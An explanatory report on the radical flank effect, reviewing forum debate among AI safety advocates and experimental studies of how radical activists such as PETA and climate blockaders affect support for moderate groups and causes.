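# How radical advocacy affects the reputation of moderates in the same cause, from PETA, Greenpeace and Westboro Baptist Church to AI safety

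## The claim that radicals damage moderates, and the terms needed to test it

The radical flank effect is how the most extreme part of a movement affects the fortunes of its milder part. A *radical flank* consists of people or groups whose tactics or demands go further than those of the rest of the movement. A *moderate group* pursues the same cause with milder tactics or demands. Both terms are relative to a movement at a given time, and neither is a judgment about who is right. Social scientists have written about the effect since the 1970s, and they have found that some radicals reduce support for their moderate allies while others increase it.

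People who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, also disagree about whether radicals damage moderates. They want policymakers to take seriously a danger that can sound like science fiction, and some fear that loud or reckless allies will make this harder.

### A forum exchange about AI safety

One statement of that fear comes from a discussion in the second half of the 2010s on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The discussion was about a post titled "Two Strange Things About AI Safety Policy", and much of it concerned why so few people who feared advanced AI were openly trying to slow AI research. One participant thought the answer was obvious. They said that AI researchers had far more power than supporters of AI safety, and that the researchers' views at the time ranged from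 indifference to agreement that didn't extend to slowing research. If researchers learned that someone wanted to halt their work, the participant argued, the indifferent ones would become hostile and the sympathetic ones would withdraw their support. Another participant said that researchers had watched ill-informed campaigns against genetically modified crops, vaccines and nuclear power, so safety advocates needed to avoid being mistaken for technophobes.

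One commenter wrote that radicals "tend to also mar the reputations of their more level-headed counterparts", and that this was the problem, not a shortage of people willing to be radical and lose their own credibility. The comment named three examples: PETA (People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals), an animal rights organisation known for shocking publicity; Greenpeace, an environmental organisation that sends boats and climbers to sites it objects to; and Westboro Baptist Church, a small Kansas congregation that pickets funerals with signs naming groups it says God hates. To the commenter, all three seemed to have attached a lasting stigma to their causes, because people judge a whole movement by its worst example. The commenter feared that radicals could do the same to AI safety just as policymakers and researchers were starting to respect it.

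The reply made two points. The first was that the three examples had more to do with tactics than with content. The second was that moderation also had drawbacks, because many people were playing down their worry about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a collapse without recovery) to avoid putting off listeners. That could work, but it also made the subject seem less urgent, and people who took the mild version at face value could reach bad conclusions on important policy decisions. The second commenter thought the number of radicals was about right, and objected only to the idea that everyone should tone down their views to win credibility with machine-learning researchers who still knew little about the problem.

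These positions are compatible. Radicals may harm moderates while excessive caution harms the cause, and a movement would then have to weigh the two harms. The reply's distinction between *tactics*, meaning how a group pursues its demands, and *agenda*, meaning what it demands, is more useful. A group can be radical in one and not in the other. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone proposed requiring permits for anyone working on more than basic statistical algorithms, and luring away the researchers making the best progress with offers of other work. That agenda is far-reaching, but people can argue for it without radical tactics. An activist might also chain herself to a laboratory door to demand a modest transparency rule.

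Of the three examples, Greenpeace fits the reply best, because many people who would never board a whaling ship want whaling to stop. PETA fits less well, because it opposes all use of animals for food, clothing and experiments, which goes well beyond better conditions on farms. Westboro fits worst, because its doctrine offends people at least as much as its pickets do. So even if all three did damage the reputation of their causes, it would remain unclear whether the person the second commenter was defending, who is calm but has an alarming opinion, has the same effect.

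The positions considered radical in AI safety at that time were also rather mild. *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) described a field in which most people thought that only research was useful and that even outreach to elites should wait. The answers Freitas-Groff had collected were mostly about substance: nobody yet knew what to ask governments for, regulation might hold back careful developers and leave the field to careless ones, and working on AI safety then was like working on climate change in 1900. He was not convinced that the public would be a liability. He thought polarisation was likely only if outreach was confrontational, not if it was careful and friendly, which again attributes the danger to tactics. He offered no data for this.

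Not every moderate is a radical who plays down their concern. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, an essay by a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes part of the difference between moderates and radicals to specialisation, since some people like working out countermeasures in detail and arguing with well-informed sceptics. It attributes most of the rest to disagreement about how large the risks are and which remedies are promising. The writer is also enthusiastic about many radical projects and has close friends who work on them, so the two camps are not fully separate. This can affect moderates' reputations, because an outsider who learns of such friendships may take them as evidence that the camps are one.

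### The weak man

The forum comment borrowed its theory, and a turn of phrase, from the blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Weak Men Are Superweapons*. A *weak man* is a terrible argument that a few unrepresentative people hold, and that an opponent draws attention to because it is easy to knock down. It differs from a straw man, which the opponent invents and nobody really holds. Alexander's main example is an atheist who explains his dislike of religion by pointing to Westboro. The church really does picket funerals, so the atheist is telling the truth, but he has chosen an easy target.

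Criticism can offend people even when it is carefully worded to exclude them. Alexander opens with an online quarrel in which Alice says she hates people who frivolously diagnose themselves with autism. Beth, who could not get to a doctor and diagnosed herself after a lot of research, takes offence even though Alice's wording excludes her. Alexander thinks Beth is right to expect that people who diagnose themselves will be judged as a group, and that her research will not protect her if Alice makes the careless ones contemptible.

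Alexander describes two ways this happens. One is a shift in what people consider typical. People think of categories as having central and marginal members. A sparrow is a central example of a bird and an ostrich a marginal one, though someone who had only ever lived among ostriches and emus would find the sparrow peculiar. Similarly, a person whose central examples of religion are Pope Francis and the Dalai Lama sees religion differently from a person who thinks first of the inquisitor Torquemada and of Fred Phelps, Westboro's founder. If a whole culture came to think of Phelps first, every religious speaker would have to spend the opening minutes of a speech explaining that they do not picket funerals, and would lose that time even if the audience believed them.

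The other is what Alexander calls the inoculation effect. People who see a bad argument for an idea refuted become more likely to doubt the idea later, even when they hear a much better argument for it. On this account, atheists who keep refuting creationism may be making their audience more resistant to forms of religion that have nothing to do with creationism. This can happen even to listeners who know that most believers are not creationists, so telling them that moderates exist would not undo it.

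The essay relies on examples and contains no measurements. It also differs from the forum comment on how the damage happens. Alexander describes an opponent who picks out an unrepresentative member and keeps the public's attention there, while the commenter describes an audience that makes the association through its own pattern-matching. If Alexander is right, the damage should depend on whether a cause has organised opponents with a motive to publicise its worst members. A cause without opponents should also suffer if the commenter is right.

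The practical advice differs even more. The commenter wanted to keep radicals in check, while Alexander reasons that people who cannot reliably set themselves apart from extremists have an interest in defending them, or at least in resisting attacks on them, because those attacks will affect everyone in the category. He regards this as an unhappy outcome that produces stupid fights between believers who do not support Westboro and atheists who do not much care about it. But it follows from his premise that nobody chooses which group others assign them to.

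Alexander also warns against using his idea too freely. He imagines an atheist whom Westboro's members really are harassing. They throw bricks through his window, send him threatening letters and picket his friends' funerals. When he asks for help, religious people tell him to stop mentioning Westboro because it makes them look bad. He answers that he has no great interest in religion and would like the bricks to stop. His complaint is fair, but it will also unfairly hurt the reputation of other believers. Anyone harmed by a movement's radicals is in his position, and a moderate who dismisses every such complaint as a smear wrongs the victim again. A reader called Adelene suggested that moderates would do better to say what they are doing about the offenders, though she added that she had never seen anyone do it.

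### Radical flanks and stigma by association

Social scientists had been working on the same problem for decades, starting from the suspicion that radicals help moderates. In *The Politics of Women's Liberation* (1975), Jo Freeman used the term "radical flank" for the more revolutionary women's groups. She saw them as an asset because other feminist organisations could appear respectable next to them. The sociologist Herbert Haines later coined the term "radical flank effect" and argued, contrary to the common view at the time, that militant Black activists had helped the mainstream civil rights groups.

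Radicals have a *negative radical flank effect* when they reduce the support, money or access that moderates in the same cause receive, and a *positive radical flank effect* when they increase it. Two habits of judgement can push the result in opposite directions. *Assimilation* means judging something as more like an extreme example it is grouped with, which is what the forum commenter had in mind. *Contrast* means judging something as less extreme because it is compared with an extreme example, which is what Freeman had observed. Contrast also works for companies. When BP acknowledged in 1997 that human-caused climate change was real and a problem, ExxonMobil's flat rejection of the idea made BP look moderate.

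A positive effect does not require anyone to change their opinion. The Rainforest Action Network, a confrontational environmental group, threatened the office supplier Staples with protests unless it sold more recycled paper, and Staples turned for help to the milder Environmental Defense Fund. The managers at Staples did not need to think better of environmentalists to find the moderate group a more comfortable partner. Surveys of attitudes would not detect this kind of gain.

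*Stigma by association* is the older concept for the harmful case. It means a loss of reputation caused by a perceived link to a discredited person or group rather than by one's own conduct. The sociologist Erving Goffman called it "courtesy stigma" in his book *Stigma* (1963). His examples included the spouse of a mental patient and the child of a former convict, whom society treats in some respects as one with their relative. He noted that the stigma weakens as it spreads, and that its tendency to spread gives people a reason to avoid or end such ties. In a political movement, the same motive leads to *dissociation*, in which a moderate group separates itself from radicals by, for example, condemning them, expelling them or setting rules for membership.

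The relatives Goffman described, however, had a relationship with the stigmatised person. A moderate group may never have met the radicals whose reputation it shares, so it may have no relationship to end. It would instead have to stop strangers from grouping the two together.

### What can rise or fall

Four things could change when radicals act, and arguments about radical flanks often treat them as one.

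| Outcome | What a researcher could measure in the case of AI safety |
|---|---|
| Support for the radicals | Approval of activists who blockade an AI company's offices |
| Support for the moderate group | Trust in a policy institute, its donations, its invitations to testify |
| Support for the cause | The share of people who want more done to prevent harm from advanced AI |
| Support for a policy | Backing for a particular law, such as mandatory safety tests |

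Opinions of the radicals, the moderates and their cause can change in different directions. A commuter stuck behind a blockade may come to detest the protesters but still favour the law they want. A donor who dislikes the protesters may give more to a moderate institute to show that the cause has sensible representatives. Or the public may become more worried about the problem while officials stop returning the institute's calls. The political scientist Devashree Gupta has classified movements by whether radicals and moderates each gain or lose, and she uses "negative" only for cases in which radicals gain at the moderates' expense. This report defines a negative radical flank effect more broadly, as harm that radicals cause to moderates, even when the radicals also lose.

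The forum comment begins with one of these outcomes, the reputations of level-headed moderates, but its examples concern another, stigma on whole causes. Evidence that most people dislike PETA would establish neither, because it is only about support for the radicals. To show damage to moderates or to a cause, a researcher has to compare their standing with what it would have been without the radicals, either by measuring it before and after a radical act or by randomly assigning people to read about one. Showing that the damage is "lasting" also requires later measurements, because a drop in the week after a protest may be gone by the next month.

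It also matters whose opinion changes. Members of the public may know a movement only through the news, and someone who has heard of AI safety only because of a blockade has no other example to compare it with. Donors usually know more about the organisations they fund and should find it easier to tell them apart. Policymakers may know the moderates personally, which ought to protect the moderates, but they also answer to voters and hear from opponents with a strong incentive to bring up the movement's worst examples. The forum commenter was worried about policymakers and about AI researchers, a group particular to this field whose cooperation any safety measure would need. Polling the general public is much easier than studying either group, but the results apply to those groups only if they judge moderates as the public does.

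## How people judge a group by its most extreme neighbour: the experiments

Assimilation and contrast have opposite effects, so anyone who says that radicals damage moderates needs to explain when each one is stronger. Social psychologists developed such an explanation in the early 1990s and tested it on judgments of politicians.

### A scandal and the politicians who had no part in it

Bless and Schwarz (1991), in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, recruited 32 students at the University of Mannheim who had no party preference. They asked half to write down the names of politicians involved in the Barschel affair, a West German scandal somewhat like Watergate. The other half did not see this question until the end. All the students rated how trustworthy they found German politicians in general, and three well-known politicians uninvolved in the affair, on a scale from 1 (not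 at all) to 11 (very).

Among students who rated politicians in general first, recalling the scandal made politicians look worse. Those who had just named the culprits gave an average rating of 3.4, while the others gave 5.0. Among students who rated the three individuals first, recalling the scandal made those three look better, with an average rating of 5.6 compared with 4.9 from the other students.

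To judge anything, people form a temporary mental picture of it and compare that picture with a standard. An example that has just come to mind, such as a disgraced politician, can end up in either. When people judge politicians in general, the culprits belong to the category, so they become part of the picture and make it worse, which is called assimilation. A single named politician is a category with one member, so the culprits can't be part of that picture. They can still serve as the standard, and most people look honest next to them, which is called contrast. Bless and Schwarz call this the inclusion/exclusion model. Under the model, the person must also be thinking of the example in a way that bears on the judgment. If the students had only had to estimate Uwe Barschel's date of birth, the psychologists would have expected no contrast, because the question would not have brought trustworthiness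 to mind.

The model applies fairly directly to movements, and implies that radicals can harm a cause's reputation while improving that of an individual moderate group within it. Someone who has just read about vandalism by animal rights activists may think less of animal rights activists in general, because the vandals belong to that group. But the same reader may think better of a particular charity that campaigns for better conditions on farms, because it looks moderate by comparison.

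Each of these comparisons was between only eight students and eight others. The fall in general trust was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference less than 5% of the time. The gain for the three individuals narrowly missed that threshold (p < .08). The evidence that the two effects differed from each other was much stronger (p < .008). Bless, Igou and colleagues later found the same reversal in *Reducing context effects by adding context information*, and also found that both effects shrank when other relevant politicians came to mind. By the same logic, an official who can think of a dozen AI safety organisations should react less to any one of them, in either direction, than someone who can think of only one.

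The damage to the category also depended on the order of the questions, and so partly on whom people had just been thinking about. When students rated the three individuals first, those who had named the culprits then trusted politicians in general more than those who had not (5.5 against 4.1). They seem to have reasoned from the favourable judgment they had just made. When students rated politicians in general first, those who had named the culprits trusted the individuals slightly less (3.5 against 4.0). Their low opinion of the class may have spread to the individuals, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

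The three politicians were well known, and Bless and Schwarz expected the opposite result for obscure ones. People who know nothing about a politician have to guess from their opinion of politicians in general, so a scandal that lowers that opinion should make them think less of the obscure politician too. Bless and Schwarz did not test this prediction, but it matters a great deal for small moderate groups that most people have never heard of.

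They also thought that hostility, or a visible resemblance to the culprits, could lead people to put an innocent politician in the same category as the culprits. Their data did not support the idea about resemblance. One of the three politicians had been involved in at least two earlier scandals, but thinking about the Barschel affair affected his ratings no differently from those of the other two.

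*How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate* (von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes, 2020) used survey data from just before and just after a real, major scandal broke late in an election campaign. Among supporters of the candidate involved, those who knew most about the scandal came to trust other politicians less. This fits the assimilation half of the model and suggests that distrust can spread even among informed and sympathetic people.

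### Radical tactics and radical agendas

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, asked the same question about activists. They ran two online experiments with a total of 2,772 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about two invented groups in the same movement, rating each one after reading about it. Only the description of the first group varied between participants, so any systematic difference in ratings of the second, moderate group had to come from that description.

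The first group had either moderate or radical tactics and, independently, either a moderate or a radical agenda, which made four versions (a two-by-two design). Real radicals tend to be extreme in both, and earlier research had not tried to separate the two.

The first experiment, with 1,116 participants, was about animal rights. Participants first read about a group whose agenda and tactics were each either moderate or radical. The group with the moderate agenda wanted better conditions on factory farms and somewhat less meat-eating, while the one with the radical agenda wanted people to stop eating animals and using animal products altogether. The moderate tactics were peaceful marches and teach-ins. Activists using radical tactics blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices and covered streets and delivery trucks with the blood and entrails of slaughtered animals, and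 some advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read about a second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held demonstrations with singing, chanting and speeches about how farm animals live.

The second experiment, about climate change, had 1,656 participants. The researchers preregistered it by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderate group, Global Warming Warning, lobbied governments, sponsored petitions, demonstrated peacefully and ran local training programmes.

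In both experiments, people supported the moderate group more if they had first read about radical tactics. Average support for the animal group was 5.25 compared with 5.01 on a 7-point scale, and average support for the climate group was 73.15 compared with 69.31 on a 100-point scale. In the climate experiment, people were also more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or go to one of its events (53.13 compared with 48.88).

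These gains are small. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, is about 0.14 in both experiments. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If someone picked one person at random from each side of the comparison, the one who had read about radical tactics would rate the moderates higher roughly 54 times in 100.

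The averages for all four versions show what the agenda did:

| What participants read about the first group | Support for the moderate animal group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.80 |

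A radical agenda had no statistically significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. When a group marched peacefully for an end to all animal farming, average support for its moderate neighbour rose slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance. This result bears on the case the forum exchange left open, of a calm person with an alarming opinion. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders pay more attention to what activists have done than to mission statements, which groups write with their image in mind.

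The agenda did affect the radicals' own popularity. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda cut support for the first group from 4.46 to 2.53, while radical tactics cut it from 3.94 to 2.99. Asking people to give up meat therefore reduced support more than the blood and entrails did. In the climate experiment too, radical tactics and a radical agenda each made the group less popular. Radicals who make an alarming demand calmly may lose much of their own support without reducing support for moderates.

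In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when the first group's agenda was moderate, but by only 0.05 when its agenda was also radical. This difference may be noise, since the interaction fell just short of significance (p = .064) and was far from significant in the climate experiment. But real groups such as PETA usually combine radical tactics with a radical agenda, and for that combination the benefit of radical tactics is less certain than the overall averages suggest.

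The moderate group seems to gain support because it looks less radical by contrast. In the climate experiment, people who had read about radical tactics rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical, at 14.94 on the 100-point scale compared with 19.14 otherwise. The animal rights experiment found a smaller shift in the same direction. People also identified with the moderate group more after reading about radical tactics. Statistical models were consistent with these two changes leading to the extra support, but they cannot establish the order of events, because the researchers measured people's perceptions without manipulating them. People might identify with a group because they already support it.

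The climate experiment also found some sign of assimilation. People who had read about radical tactics thought that *others* would approve of the moderate group more, and people who believed this tended to support the group more themselves. Once the researchers statistically removed that part of the effect, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative. They interpreted this as a partial tendency to hold the radicals' behaviour against the moderates, which stronger effects in the other direction had hidden. If they are right, both processes can operate in the same person at once.

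Neither experiment found that radical tactics damaged the wider cause. The tactics did not change how likely people said they were to eat less meat, nor did they lower support for climate policies. These results differ from what the scandal study might suggest, but people's opinions about meat or energy policy probably depend much less on their views of activists than their trust in politicians depends on their views of particular politicians.

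### Why the laboratory may favour contrast

Simpson and colleagues warned that their procedure probably favoured contrast. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. With a longer gap, they might remember only a vague impression of fanatical activists and apply it to the next group they came across. Nor did anyone in the experiments try to link the groups. Opponents of a real movement have reason to link them, and the weak man is one way to do it. The researchers thought that if opponents persuaded the public that the two groups were the same or close allies, the benefit would shrink and might turn into harm. On the other hand, the moderates in the experiments said nothing about the radicals, and a moderate group that publicly distanced itself from them might have gained more.

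People answered the same questions about both groups, and a first answer can anchor the second, pulling it closer. Anchoring would have made the groups' ratings more alike, reducing any contrast between them, so it cannot explain the gain.

The moderate groups' gains also call for caution because participants were told about the groups before rating them. The groups were invented, and Bless and Schwarz predicted that unknown politicians would be harmed. These groups probably gained because every participant first read a description of the moderate group's aims and methods and answered questions to show that they had understood it. Participants had no need to guess what the group was like from their opinion of activists in general. Few people ever get such a briefing on a policy institute, and a legislator's assistant who sees an unfamiliar name on a meeting request may know only what kind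 of group it is. The experiments do not test that situation, which is closer to the one the forum commenter feared.

In addition, every participant read about the moderate group alongside a neighbour, either radical or moderate. The result therefore concerns the effect of a neighbour turning to violence or sabotage, not the effect of gaining a radical neighbour where there was none.

### A second research team and a failed replication

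Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran two similar experiments before Simpson and colleagues had published theirs, so the two teams arrived at the idea separately. Dasch's team also asked whether a moderate neighbour makes radicals look worse. Participants read an invented newspaper article about a larger group and a smaller one. Both groups were peaceful in one version and violent in another, and in the third the larger was peaceful and the smaller violent. The team checked whether the moderates gained by comparing ratings of the larger group in the mixed version with ratings of the same group, described in the same words, when both were peaceful. They checked whether the radicals lost by comparing ratings of the smaller group in the mixed version with its ratings when both were violent.

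The first study had 485 participants in the United Kingdom and was about a university that had cut back on environmentally friendly food at its events. The peaceful group, PlanetVeg, held a demonstration and emailed staff and students. In the violent version, a second group, SuperGreens, harassed people who showed no interest in its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. Support for PlanetVeg was 4.12 on a 7-point scale when SuperGreens was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful. The effect size (d) was 0.50, more than three times what Simpson and colleagues had found. The comparison with PlanetVeg did not significantly hurt SuperGreens.

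The second study, with 455 participants in the United States, had nearly the reverse result. The article described a campaign against fracking in Uintah County, whose activists had split into two groups over tactics. The violent group rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. It received less support next to a peaceful group (1.91) than next to another violent one (2.70). The peaceful group's gain, from 3.56 to 3.83, was not statistically significant. The gain was larger and significant among participants sympathetic to environmental causes, but it did not differ significantly from the gain among other participants, so it is unclear whether sympathy matters.

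Dasch and colleagues suggest that the split may help explain why the studies differed, because the first article did not give the groups a shared past. They also report that the moderates' gain and the radicals' loss each appear in both studies once they adjust each group's ratings for the other's. That adjustment is somewhat suspect, because the article itself had changed the ratings they were adjusting for.

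Their results also complicate the explanation by contrast. Participants in the first study rated PlanetVeg as slightly more extreme when SuperGreens was violent (2.32 against 2.08), although they supported and identified with it more. In the second study, the peaceful group's perceived extremity did not change. Neither study replicated Simpson and colleagues' finding that moderates looked less radical next to radicals. Perhaps people side with the more decent of two groups without changing how extreme they think it is.

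*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) did not reproduce the large gain in the first study. It repeated the PlanetVeg experiment with 127 people in the United States, leaving out the version in which both groups were violent. Participants saw the violent group as more radical, so the articles had worked as intended, but support for PlanetVeg hardly differed (d = 0.03). Kane pointed to the small sample, which had proportionally fewer women and conservatives than the original, and to signs that some participants had misunderstood the comprehension questions or not paid attention. The original participants also lived in another country.

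| Experiment | People in the comparison | Moderates' gain from a radical neighbour (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, university food | 319 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 305 | 0.16 |
| Kane, university food | 127 | 0.03 |

The results conflict less than the labels "significant" and "failed to replicate" suggest. The fracking study's non-significant gain is about the same size as the significant gains in the two largest experiments, but the study had too few participants to distinguish a gain of that size from chance. A reliable test would need about 1,600. Kane's sample was even smaller, large enough to cast doubt on a gain of 0.50 but not to rule out one of 0.14. The first PlanetVeg result is the outlier. The most plausible reading is that a clearly described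 moderate group gains a little from a radical neighbour, and none of the five comparisons showed a loss.

### Newer experiments, mostly on climate protest

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* poses the biggest challenge to that reading. This preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens tested reactions to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control condition, the extreme actions lowered support for the group responsible, consistent with other studies. They also lowered people's willingness to join the climate movement and their support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the more extreme the action, the larger the drop. A more moderate climate group gained no detectable support. If the researchers divided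 participants evenly between the four actions and the control, each condition had about 1,600 people, which should have been enough to detect a gain of the size Simpson and colleagues reported.

This experiment is the strongest experimental evidence so far on whether radicals harm a cause, because it was large and its participants resembled the national population. It gives more support to the forum commenter's fear of damage to the cause than to the fear of damage to level-headed colleagues. It does not show that the damage lasts.

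*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) reports a German experiment that used real organisations instead of invented ones. In June 2023, 1,698 people each read one of three versions of a news report about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. The protesters stood in a park beside the ministry, blocked the street, or blocked the street and were attacked by a driver. On an 11-point scale, approval of their actions was 8.0 for the park protest, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the attack. Support for their demands did not change, and neither did feelings about climate activists in general or about Fridays for Future, the moderate movement that grew out of school strikes. The blockade did not affect which parties people were inclined to vote for.

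This result is less reassuring for moderates than it looks, because feelings about Last Generation, the group known for gluing its members to roads, did not change either. Joly and colleagues suspected that one fictional report could not override the impressions that months of news coverage had left. A memory check supports this, since 23% of the people who had read about the protest in the park believed that the activists had blocked a street. The experiment therefore measured how one more blockade affects groups that people already have opinions about, and it cannot show what the whole series of blockades had done by then. The sample was also two-thirds male and further to the left than the German population, though the pattern was much the same among regular car users and voters for right-wing parties.

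An Austrian experiment may explain some of the disagreement. In *They're going too far*, researchers showed 1,407 adults a moderate climate group that either endorsed or distanced itself from another group's actions, which were either radical or peaceful. Radical actions increased support for the moderates only when the moderates distanced themselves. Moderates who endorsed radical actions got neither more nor less support than those who endorsed peaceful ones. Unlike the American experiments, this one did not include moderates who stayed silent, so it is hard to say how much distancing helps compared with saying nothing.

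Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two more experiments in which people again thought disruptive climate protesters less moral than moderate ones and supported their group less. In other movements, researchers have described an "activist's dilemma", in which mild protest goes unnoticed while extreme protest attracts attention that erodes support for the movement. The two climate experiments found no evidence that the wider climate movement suffered, which conflicts with the French result.

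These experiments measure opinions minutes after people have read a text. Evidence from German news articles and readers' comments suggests that the effects may soon fade. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* reports that recent coverage of Last Generation was associated with more relative support for Fridays for Future in news outlets and in left-leaning readers' comments, but with less in right-leaning comments. Most of these shifts disappeared over longer periods. The split between readers also suggests that the American finding that party made no difference may not hold outside the experiments. Simpson and colleagues gave Republicans and Democrats the same neutral description, whereas newspaper readers choose their own sources.

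Findings in the wider literature are also mixed. According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radicals usually affect moderates, sometimes strengthening them and sometimes weakening them.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the same radicals could harm one moderate group and help another. No experiment has measured these quantities.

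Suppose that people judge how extreme a group is on a scale from 0 to 10. A moderate group's actual conduct merits a 2 and a radical group's a 9. The radicals get 60% of the movement's news coverage and the moderates 40%, so someone who knows the movement only from the news forms an average image of it:

0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2

That is already far closer to the radicals than to the moderates, even if the moderates have many more members.

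Now suppose two observers judge the moderate group. The first has barely heard of it, and bases half of the rating on the movement's image and half on what the group does. The second knows it well, and gives the image only a tenth of the weight and the group's actions the rest. This is the assimilation step. In the contrast step, both observers lower their rating by 0.7 because the moderates look milder next to a group rated 9.

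| Observer | Weight on the movement's image | Rating after assimilation | Rating after contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely knows the group | 0.5 | 0.5 × 6.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Knows the group well | 0.1 | 0.1 × 6.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.42 | 1.72 |

Without the radicals, both observers would have rated the group at 2. The first, who doesn't know the moderates, now thinks they are more extreme than they are, which harms their reputation. The second, who does know them, now thinks they are milder than they are, which helps it.

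If *w* is the weight an observer gives the movement's image, assimilation adds 4.2 × *w* to the rating, because the image is 4.2 points above the moderates' true position. Contrast subtracts 0.7, so the two effects cancel when *w* is one sixth. The moderates gain with observers who give the image less weight than that and lose with those who give it more. Participants in the American experiments had just read a description of the moderate group, so they presumably gave the image less than one sixth of the weight.

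The example makes two important simplifications. It gives both observers the same contrast correction, which favours the unknown group. In Bless and Schwarz's model, an observer who has already included the radicals in their impression of the group should not also compare the group against them, so the stranger's rating would get no correction and stay at 4.1. The example also assumes that perceived extremity determines support, but the people who backed PlanetVeg more thought it slightly more extreme.

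Still, opponents can affect how people rate the moderates. They can increase the radicals' share of coverage by keeping them in the news, or raise *w* by persuading people that the two groups are the same. If the radicals' share of coverage rises from 60% to 90%, the movement's image moves to 8.3 and the break-even weight falls from one sixth to one ninth. An observer who gives the image a weight of 0.15 would then go from rating the moderates at 1.93, slightly better than they deserve, to about 2.25, slightly worse, although neither group has changed its behaviour.

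## PETA and the animal protection movement

These ideas can be checked against real organisations in the animal protection movement. Psychologists have run experiments with advertisements by PETA, one of the forum commenter's examples. A lobbyist funded by food companies spent years telling Americans that a much milder organisation was PETA in disguise.

### What made PETA notorious

According to Girgen's *Constructing Animal Rights Activism as a Social Threat*, PETA had fewer than 100 members in 1980. It grew into the largest animal rights organisation in the world, and much of its fame comes from campaigns designed to shock. From the early 1990s, models and celebrities posed nude on its posters, saying they would rather go naked than wear fur. In 2003 PETA opened "Holocaust on Your Plate", a touring exhibition that put photographs of Nazi concentration camps next to photographs of farm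 animals. Jewish organisations condemned it, and PETA's president, Ingrid Newkirk, apologised two years later for the pain it had caused.

PETA defends its stunts by arguing that news outlets ignore sober arguments about animals but cover controversy, so causing offence at least starts a discussion. It does get attention, with more than five million Facebook followers by July 2020, compared with about 900,000 for Oxfam. In a survey of 1,000 US residents, almost half had come across stories about PETA and animal well-being (Ortez, Bir and colleagues, 2020, *Perceptions of Prominent Animal Welfare and Veterinary Care Organizations*).

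The exhibition also expressed PETA's beliefs. *Identity Shifting* (Atkins-Sayre, 2005) treats PETA's comparisons of animal and human atrocities as part of an effort to wear down the divide between animals and humans. People who took offence may have been reacting to that agenda as much as to the photographs, so the outcry isn't evidence of the tactics' effect alone. The nude posters are easier to study because PETA has also promoted the same campaigns with fully dressed women.

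### Experiments with advertisements and break-ins

*When Sex Doesn't Sell* (Bongiorno, Bain and Haslam, 2013) tested how sexualised advertisements affect support for PETA. In the first experiment, 82 male students at an Australian university each looked at three real PETA advertisements. Half saw women who were nude or in lingerie, and the other half saw clothed women in advertisements from the same campaigns. The students then rated how willing they were to support PETA, for example by signing a PETA petition, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.65 after the sexualised advertisements and 3.28 after the others. The men found the sexualised versions more arousing, but arousal had no significant relationship with support.

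In the second experiment, 280 American men and women each saw six advertisements. The result was similar (2.73 compared with 3.18), and the gap did not differ significantly between the sexes. The psychologists also asked participants for up to four ideas for making people care more about animals. Those who had seen the sexualised advertisements gave an average of 0.66 helpful ideas, compared with 0.96 for the others.

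Bongiorno and her colleagues attribute both results to dehumanisation. Participants rated the women in the sexualised advertisements lower on traits such as "civilized" and "refined", and those who gave lower ratings also tended to support PETA less. On this account, an advertisement that reduces concern for women is less effective at raising concern for animals.

The ratings measured harm to PETA, and the count of ideas measured harm to the cause, though only in that people came up with fewer ways to help animals a few minutes later. Neither experiment measured opinions of any other organisation. The harm to the cause may not have come through PETA's reputation. In the second experiment, support for PETA and the number of helpful ideas were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). If people had lost interest in helping animals because they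 thought less of PETA, the two should have fallen together. Since everyone saw PETA advertisements of one kind or the other, the experiments can't show whether animals would be better off if PETA did not advertise at all.

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) tested how extreme protest tactics affect support for a movement. It reported six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020). In the experiment on animal rights, activists either broke into an animal testing laboratory and released the animals or marched peacefully outside, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Activist's Dilemma*, an article on an early version of the research. Participants gave less support to the activists who broke in. Extreme actions also reduced support for the other movements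 studied, and in five of the six experiments, people's negative reactions led them to support the movement's central cause less.

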